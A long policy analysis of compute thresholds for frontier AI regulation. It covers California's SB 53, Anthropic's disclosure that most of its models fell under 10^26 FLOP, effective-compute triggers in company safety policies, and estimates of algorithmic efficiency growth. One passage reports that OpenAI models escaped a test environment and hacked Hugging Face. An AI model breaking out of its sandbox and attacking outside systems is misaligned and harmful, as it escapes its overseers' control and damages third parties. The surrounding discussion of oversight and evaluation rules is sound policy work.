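Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an essay published the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer Chinese account, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. He thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. But in his view, capability is now less closely tied to the compute used in any single run.

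This is strong evidence against the 10^26 line, but Anthropic gave no FLOP total for any model. "Considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, and the difference matters a lot for where a new line should go. Kaplan published loss and capability scores for individual models, but without their FLOP totals, outsiders can't work out how much capability Anthropic gets from a given amount of compute.

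"Most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov takes the exceptions to be Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5. If so, the models under the line would be mainly earlier Opus versions and smaller, cheaper models. Some of those advanced the frontier when they came out, so the disclosure would still show that the line misses frontier models, though not that it misses the most capable model at any given moment.

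SB 53 counts a model's training compute up to release, so a total for pretraining alone would be of little use in judging whether a model falls below the line. backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, it covers the main stages that SB 53 lists. It is unclear whether the figure also covers synthetic data or the training of larger "teacher" models, but the law doesn't require developers to count either.

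Some suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had been campaigning for a lower line for six months and the disclosure helps its case. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and said a lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. A company that wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to disclose that its models fall outside the law.

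Outsiders had been guessing too high. Nesov, an informed observer, had estimated that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, but after the disclosure was using a figure about four times lower. That correction is as large as a whole 4× escalation step. Even raw compute is hard to estimate without an inspector's access to the chips and logs.

### Did the line let a real incident through?

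In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

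According to IT之家, McCandlish blames the compute line for the gap. He may be right, but the line is probably not the only cause. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company normally causes neither, so lowering the line alone might still have left the hack unreported. Newsom's response suggests that he also sees a problem with the definition. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones, and did not mention the 10^26 line.

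### Would 10^25 be a better line?

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which the EU's AI Act also uses.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP, so the line would be a hundred times too low and would catch developers of much less capable systems. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't, so the rule would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

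Four days later, the disclosure undercut the first half of this argument. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, then Sacks's figure of 10^27 is at least ten times too high for them. He could still be right about other companies or the very largest models. But his argument also depends on a model trained with a hundredth of that compute being far from the frontier, and in Anthropic's experience, a model trained with less than a tenth of it can be at the frontier.

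The worry that a lower line would burden small firms is harder to dismiss. At 2025 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost something like ten million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The burden on such a start-up would depend on the rest of the rule. Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, and SB 53 already has a revenue test for its heaviest duties. With such a test, a lower line would mostly add models from companies the law already covers. Sacks has a point if there is no such test, since SB 53's lighter duties apply to any developer over the line, whatever its revenue.

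Neither side says much about how long a 10^25 FLOP line would last. The 10^26 line dates from late 2023, three years before the disclosure. For each line, the table shows how many FLOP 2023 methods would have needed to get the same result, assuming two of the efficiency growth rates used earlier.

| Growth in efficiency | 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 | 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
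| 10× a year | 10^29 | 10^28 |

If progress is 3× a year, Anthropic's line would still be almost three times looser than the original line was when Biden signed the order. At 10× a year, it would be a hundred times looser. A tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress at the slower rate, or one year at the faster. Lowering the line to 10^25 is sensible, but the legislature would have to lower the line again before long, and each time it would have to rely on compute totals that companies normally keep secret.

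McCandlish seems to accept this, since the same post says that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. California may be moving that way. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for independent testing through all stages of training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Neither measure is a FLOP limit. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to take the recommendations to the legislature in January, when the first review of SB 53's definitions is due.

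### A gate that nobody has to reach

If a reporting law sets its compute threshold in the wrong place, some reports will be missing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a law like that can still serve its purpose with some reports missing. A misplaced threshold matters more when training restarts in steps, because evaluators decide at each threshold whether training may continue.

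A halt might cap training at 10^26 FLOP, because that number is already in law, and raise the cap 4× after each gate. A developer whose best model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP (an invented figure that fits the disclosure) could then increase its compute 2.5 times without asking anyone. If its methods also improved 3× a year, after two years it could train a model with 22 times the effective compute of its last one. At 10× a year, it could reach 250 times. The developer would stay below the cap throughout, so it would never request a step and no evaluator would have to approve one. If Kaplan's claim about staying at the frontier under 10^26 FLOP is correct, this could go on for years.

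Starting from the largest run that inspectors have confirmed a developer completed would remove the spare 2.5× but not the rest. It would also raise a question of fairness. If Sacks is right about other companies' leading models and McCandlish is right about Claude, developers with roughly comparable models differ more than tenfold in the FLOP they use. A common cap high enough for the less efficient companies would let Anthropic increase its training FLOP by a factor of ten. Separate caps, each a multiple of the developer's own last run, would give the least efficient developer the largest allowance, which it could keep after adopting better methods.

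A rule in raw FLOP would therefore need a second trigger for its gates, one that applies even when a developer isn't seeking more compute. It could require an evaluation of every new frontier model before the developer uses it, or evaluations at fixed intervals. The FLOP limit would still cap the amount of arithmetic in a training run.

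## Company safety policies that set steps in effective compute

Companies have already written rules that combine two triggers, one for growth in training and one for the passage of time. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy that called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had risen by a set multiple. Of the sixteen companies that made safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, only these three had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Every policy in the first generation therefore used effective compute. All three companies have since dropped the multiples.

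### The first rules

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by the harm they could do and required stronger protections at each higher level. To detect when a model was nearing the next level, staff would test it after every 4× increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

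OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on December 18, 2023. Under it, OpenAI would evaluate its models often enough to catch any significant change in capability, including after any increase in effective compute of more than 2× and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough". The second condition looks redundant, because a better algorithm should raise effective compute anyway. OpenAI didn't define effective compute, so it is hard to tell whether the company added that condition in case its measurements were slow or incomplete.

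Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every 6× increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The forum post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objected that this was an aim and not a commitment.

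| Policy | In effect or published | Multiple of effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | 4× | 3 months |
| OpenAI, Beta | December 18, 2023 | More than 2× | None beside the multiple |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | 6× (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 4× | 6 months of post-training gains |

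The multiples differ less in their effect on loss than in size. Under the scaling law from the first section with α = 0.1, a 2× step reduces the loss above the floor by about 7 per cent, a 4× step by 13 per cent and a 6× step by 16 per cent.

The meaning of these multiples depends on how each company defines effective compute. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Staff would estimate it by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example through loss on a test set. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. According to a footnote, 6× corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That is consistent with a rise in raw compute alone, because compute grows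 with the square of model size if parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4. If part of the 6× came from better algorithms, the model would grow less.

The word "effective" is easy to miss. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company would test again whenever the compute used in training increased six-fold. Google DeepMind's actual rule counts effective compute, so if algorithms had become three times as efficient since the last test, a doubling of raw compute would trigger a new one. Under the rule as reported, raw compute could rise 6× before the next test, an 18× increase in effective compute.

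### How much room the tests left

Anthropic paired its 4× interval between tests with a 6× safety buffer. It meant to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while its effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level. If that level is T, models should trigger the tests from T/6 upwards. In the worst case, a model just under T/6 passes, and the next test comes at 4 × T/6, or about 0.67T. The model is still below T, and its effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 while evaluators finish their work.

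Google DeepMind's testing interval and minimum buffer were both 6×, so with the minimum buffer, a model that narrowly passed one test could reach the danger threshold by the next. Anthropic also considered testing every 2× at higher safety levels, which with the same 6× buffer would leave a 3× margin at the next test.

The margin depends on measuring the step correctly. If staff underestimated a rise in effective compute by a factor of 1.5, a step they recorded as 4× would really be 6×, and the model could reach the threshold before anyone tested it again. The estimates of efficiency growth in the first section differ by much more than a factor of 1.5.

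Nobody knows a run's effective compute in advance, so Anthropic planned to measure it during training, while a rule could still require stopping the run. But a half-trained model hasn't been through all its fine-tuning and may test as weaker than it will be once finished. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning for these tests and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining difference. A gate in a restart could work the same way if a developer started a run with permission to train only until the next measurement.

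### Why the policies also set a time limit

Anthropic's definition of effective compute included fine-tuning techniques, but its example measure, loss on a test set, doesn't show most of their effect. Anthropic set the three-month limit to catch gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on October 15, 2024, and doubled the maximum time between tests to six months. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing more thoroughly and developing better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the same rule and says the limit is set in calendar time because the company had no metric that could estimate the effect of post-training improvements more precisely.

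A footnote in the 2025 text allows a rough estimate of the change's effect. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to May 2024, the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2× a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8× and, more informally, the effect of post-training 3×. At that rate, post-training progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If a model also gained just under 4× in pretraining between tests, the total would be about 5.3× under the old three-month limit, which is within a 6× buffer, but 6.9× under the new six-month limit, which exceeds it.

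By then Anthropic had also dropped the 6× buffer, because it had concluded that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff would informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training and better techniques before the next round of tests.

The same growth rates suggest that developers usually reached the three-month limit before the 4× multiple. More compute and better algorithms together raised effective compute about 11.8× a year, so a developer on the trend would take almost seven months to reach 4×, and the time limit would pass twice in that period. The multiple mattered mainly when a company trained a model much larger than its last one, so that progress came in one jump.

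### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the 4× trigger for its full evaluation protocol. The same announcement reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal coding test, while Claude 3 Opus solved 38 per cent. Each problem required the model to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase, given a plain-language description.

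Critics thought a model that improved so much at a task so close to real work almost certainly warranted a full evaluation. They argued that if the rule didn't require one, the 4× step was too large.

The scores alone don't show that Anthropic miscounted, because converting 38 and 64 per cent into a multiple of compute would require a curve of how earlier models' scores on that test rose with training compute, which Anthropic didn't publish. Scores may climb so steeply in that range that a 3× step is enough to produce the gain. Or much of the gain may have come from post-training on code, which would barely change loss on general text. In that case, Anthropic could have applied its measure correctly and still missed the improvement that mattered most.

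A more technical argument concerned *overtrained* models. For a given amount of compute, a developer gets the lowest loss at a certain ratio of data to parameters, commonly put at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that, which takes extra compute but makes the model cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably such a model, since the commentary *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that companies at the time were generally leaving their largest models as they were and making faster, cheaper ones good enough for most work.

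One commentator described three models trained with the same method, where N is the number of parameters in the first.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Raw compute | Step counted from compute | Step counted from performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | N | 20N | 120N² | – | – |
| Overtrained | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | 3× | 1× |
| Larger, balanced | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | 3× | 9× |

The overtrained model uses three times the compute of the first model and performs about as well. The larger model uses three times the compute of the overtrained one, and all the improvement comes in this second step. If staff measure each step from the previous model's compute, neither step reaches 4×, and the company could make a jump worth 9× without triggering a test.

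Another commentator replied that this example used raw compute. Effective compute is supposed to reflect performance, so the first two models should have the same value, and the last step should count as 9×. The first commentator answered that people also calculate effective compute another way. They compare two methods on balanced training runs, and if the newer one needs a fifth of the compute, they multiply the raw compute of every later run by 5. This corrects for the better method but not for an unusual balance of parameters and data, so the steps are still 3× and 3×.

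Anthropic's 2023 wording seems closer to the performance reading because it mentions loss. But it is still ambiguous, because the compute a model "would have taken" with older techniques depends on whether the hypothetical older run is balanced or also overtrained. Nobody in the exchange had seen a detailed account of Anthropic's calculation.

The loophole also depends on which model the company counts from. The larger model is 9× above the first by either measure, so a company that always compares with the last model it fully tested would catch it. But if the three-month limit had led the company to test the overtrained model in between, the count would restart there, and the final step would be only 3× by compute. The time limit, meant as a second safeguard, would then weaken the first. Measuring the step by performance avoids this, because the final step is 9× from either model.

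### A revised definition and a cap

Anthropic's 2025 text defines effective compute more clearly than its earlier wording did. Under this definition, a K-fold increase in effective compute means that a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks improves as much as it would if the baseline model's training compute were multiplied by K. Staff planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, and to compare each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment.

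This answers most of the argument about overtraining, and a jump in coding ability from pretraining would now show up in the measurement. Gains from post-training would still be picked up only at the six-month limit. The company also has to choose the weights, and giving coding less weight produces a smaller multiple for the same model. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

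The 2025 text also provides for something close to a halt in training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model with comparable or greater capabilities, defined as at least 1× the first model's effective compute, until it had that security. This applied even if temporary measures protected the first model. Staff would compare each new model with the first one during pretraining and pause training if the new model caught up. For a model just below a danger threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could allow a step smaller than the standard 4× in effective compute.

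Anthropic also used effective compute for a third purpose, to recognise when AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. Its three estimated growth rates multiply to about 35× a year, so two years' progress in one year would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×. Squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in it. Without the informal 3× estimate for post-training, the least certain of the three, the yearly rate is 11.8× and its square is about 140×, so including that estimate raises the threshold roughly nine-fold.

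### What replaced the multiples

Google DeepMind dropped the 6× figure when it revised its framework in February 2025. Instead, it said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that showed an exceptional jump in capability. The company had called the first version exploratory and expected to change it substantially.

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI now measures the dangerous capabilities it tracks both during development and at each deployment the framework covers. It explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests it could run at that pace. This reasoning is a direct objection to any trigger based on training compute. In principle, a measure of effective compute that included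 post-training would still register such gains, but no company had published one.

OpenAI changed its test for self-improving AI in a similar way. In 2023, its example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that could find and confirm a 2× gain in compute efficiency by itself. That gain would have been nearly enough to set off OpenAI's trigger without any additional FLOP. The 2025 test requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement, such as from o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

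Anthropic kept its 4× rule longest, but it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, no longer uses the multiple but keeps a time limit in a new form. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

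Effective compute appears only in an example illustrating the threshold for faster research. If normal yearly progress were 3× in compute and 3× in efficiency, a 9× "effective scaleup", then doubling the rate of progress would mean an effective scaleup of about 81× in a year. Even this threshold now refers to overall capabilities, and Anthropic admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the old one committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. It came to think that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. This reason has little to do with units, and it would matter much less under an agreement that bound all companies. Anthropic's other reasons apply to a treaty as well as to a company policy. It had found that detailed testing methods go out of date as research moves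 on, and that it couldn't specify far in advance which evaluations would be needed.

### A figure that only the developer can work out

To check whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below 4×, an outsider would have needed Anthropic's scaling curve for its older methods, its test set and the new model's results on that set, none of which Anthropic published. People who followed the company closely had to infer the model's design from its price, and they could not establish which of two definitions applied. In their own example, the choice of definition changed a step from 3× to 9×.

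Steps were also hard to compare between companies, because a 6× step at Google DeepMind might have been smaller than a 4× step at Anthropic if the two used different test data or baselines. Both companies could change their own rules. Anthropic had to consult an outside trust and then get its board's approval, but it did not need any regulator or competitor to agree when it doubled the time limit, redefined the unit or removed the trigger.

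None of this is evidence that Anthropic cheated. The stakes were modest, because reaching 4× obliged the company to run more tests and a low estimate would have saved it some staff time. Under a rule that limits training itself, a low estimate would let a developer train a stronger model before the next gate. The developer would be much more tempted to lower its estimate, and could do so without lying outright because the figure depends on so many defensible choices.

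Outside review could help, but the current arrangements wouldn't give the public a figure to check. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires external review only in limited cases, chiefly when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Reviewers may see nearly everything and publish their disagreements, but they may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version of that framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

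One critic of the Sonnet decision suggested a check that would require the company to disclose fewer secrets. Before testing a new model, the company would use its main metric to predict the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. If any score was at least 10 per cent above the prediction, the company would have to reconsider both the metric and the size of the step. Outsiders could compare the predictions with the results without learning how the company trained the model, if the company published its predictions beforehand and let someone else run the tests.

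## Four ways of estimating the efficiency factor

An official body that didn't want to depend on developers' own figures would have to estimate the efficiency factor A from public evidence. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this for language models. Their work produced the range of 3× to 60× a year that Barnett quotes, though the two ends come from quite different measurements.

### A scaling law with time terms

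The usual baseline is about 3× a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results that developers had published between 2012 and 2023 for language models tested on Wikitext and the Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law that includes the date. In outline:

L = L∞ + p / (N × e^(gt))^α + q / (D × e^(ht))^β

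As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The new variable, t, is the number of years since a baseline. The equation adds t to an ordinary scaling law, in which one part of the loss falls as the model grows and another falls as the data grow. Adding t allows newer models to reach the same loss with fewer parameters or less data. The rates of improvement are g for parameters and h for data.

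The fitting program looks for the values of g, h and the other constants that best match all the results together. If a 2023 model reaches the loss of a much larger 2015 model, the ordinary terms can't account for it, so the fit raises g or h. To read off the efficiency factor, recall that C ≈ 6 × N × D. Effective compute is then 6 × (N × e^(gt)) × (D × e^(ht)), and dividing by C gives

A = e^((g + h)t)

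Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This makes g + h about 1.04 a year, which is a yearly factor of e^1.04, or 2.8. People usually round this to 3×.

The study is widely cited for 3× a year, but its estimate is very uncertain. The first version had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference has a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year.

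A more basic problem is that the equation gives every developer the same efficiency at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false in his essay for Epoch AI. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, fitting the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the resulting bias could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. If that means a ninth of g + h, the estimate falls from 2.8× a year to 1.12×.

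The division between g and h is also unstable. Ho recalls that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data to parameters while hardly changing the total. The study covers only pretraining, up to 2023.

### The compute needed for a fixed capability score

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether it can write software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore replaced loss with a single capability score, which they fitted to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They relate a model's score S to its raw compute C:

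S = s × ln C + b

The slope s is the number of points a model gains when its compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The intercept b represents the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach last year's score with e^(Δb/s) times less compute.

To find s, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but shared the same data and algorithms. They had enough information for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, and

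e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given score fell about 6× a year.

A modest error in the slope s changes the estimate a lot, because s divides the exponent. Llama 2, with a slope of 0.20, gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, with a slope of 0.12, gives 20×. The full range across the three families is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They excluded models they knew were distilled from larger ones, but including these lowered the central estimate only slightly, to 5×.

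The same fit gives a direct estimate of what might happen during a halt. With training compute fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Two years of that is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. (The calculation assumes that research continues at its usual pace while training compute stands still, which a real halt might well prevent.)

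As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for newer models that had reached the same narrow band of scores with less compute. In each band, they drew a line through the models that successively set the record for least compute. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of around 10×. This agrees only loosely with the 6× estimate, which Ho and colleagues trust more.

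Fitting a trend line to a few models can easily make a difference between companies look like progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. The gap arose because the two companies differed in how much capability they got from their compute, since methods obviously didn't improve fivefold that month.

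### Catching up with an earlier frontier

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses this kind of line-drawing as its main method. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once someone has already built a model at that level.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, Scher found the first model to reach it and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of progress at that level. These are some of the results:

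| Index level | Yearly fall in compute needed | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6× | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1× | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median across all levels is 16× a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, weighting each by a personal judgement of how reliable its line was, and got 57× (rounded to 60× in the title). Scher's overall estimate, which takes other evidence into account, was about 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

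Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make rapid catch-up more plausible. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on benchmarks. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold a year. But the smaller model generated about seven times as much text in the index's tests, which offset some of the compute saved in training.

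Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that a method whose results range from about 2× to 30,000× isn't reliable. Shah also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism.

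The broader criticism still holds. When Scher left out one record-setting model at a time, the estimate for level 35 ranged from 21× to about 9,500× a year. The method is also biased in a way that more data wouldn't necessarily fix. It selects the model with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated is especially likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. Shah added that newer models' training data is more likely to include the benchmark questions, and that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks.

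Even so, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catching up. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20× fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and Shah forecast about 13×. They disagreed more about how much the method had proved than about the likely rate.

Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI reviews all these estimates and arrives at the best guess of 10× a year given in the first section. Ho tested the guess against pairs of models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, which is roughly five years older, and the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using other GPT models' scores to convert that improvement into compute gives an efficiency gain of only 2× to 5× a year. A gain of 10× a year would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier.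 Ho finds that hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs, unless better data or greater scale explain much of the gain.

### Training old and new methods side by side

All the estimates so far come from models that companies and laboratories had already trained for their own purposes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models so they could change one thing at a time. They wanted to find the inventions behind the 22,000× efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, a figure they attribute to Ho and colleagues' study.

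One study replaced single components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design from the first section, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

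Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, which is where the first section's example of an advantage that grows with compute comes from. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a curve to each design:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's curve is steeper. Its efficiency factor relative to the LSTM is the compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer's loss, divided by the Transformer's compute, C. This factor is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 2.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer was invented, the curves imply a factor of about 77×, more than ten times the 7.2× that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty.

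The second gain that depends on scale came from a correction to the scaling laws. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model and only a little into more data. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Under the earlier advice, larger runs were further out of balance, so the correction saved more compute in them.

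Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Together | about 3,360× |

The experiments account for a gain of 3,360×, which is 15 per cent of the earlier estimate of 22,000× and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But efficiency gains multiply, and on a logarithmic scale the experiments account for 81 per cent of that estimate. A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is about 2.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with 2.8× a year, although 22,000× over the same period works out nearer 2.5×. The move to the Transformer and the better balance together make up 88 per cent of the logarithmic gain that the experiments explain.

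The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that its training took less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to hold over another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The upper end exceeds the whole gain the experiments were supposed to explain. Few researchers have studied how best to train LSTMs at scale, so better settings might also narrow the difference.

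The experiments are more convincing about small models, where they need less extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, or about 1.3× a year. The same inventions raised efficiency much faster for developers with large budgets.

### The same step measured against two references

If efficiency depends on scale, the size of an escalation step depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer increases raw compute 4× without changing its Transformer recipe. For the same new model, effective compute rises 4× if the reference is that Transformer, but by 4^(0.093/0.067), or nearly 7×, if the reference is an LSTM.

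In a starker example, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency factor grows 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, simply because the models are getting larger, but stays at 2× every year when measured against an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

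An old reference therefore makes progress look faster for as long as training runs grow. An office would do better to choose a recent method, so that a rise in A meant developers had found something new since then. It would still have to state the scale, because an invention can look useless in small runs and help in large ones. An invention that developers found during a halt might show its full value only after the limit went up.

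Freezing C during a halt would hold back the gains that depend on scale. Some of those gains would then arrive at the restart, in the same step as the additional compute. A conversion factor that rises smoothly over time would therefore be too high at the end of the halt and could be too low for the steps that follow.

### Where to set the finish line

Another way to measure progress is to choose one level of performance and track how much compute successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 model, with 1/44 of the compute. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

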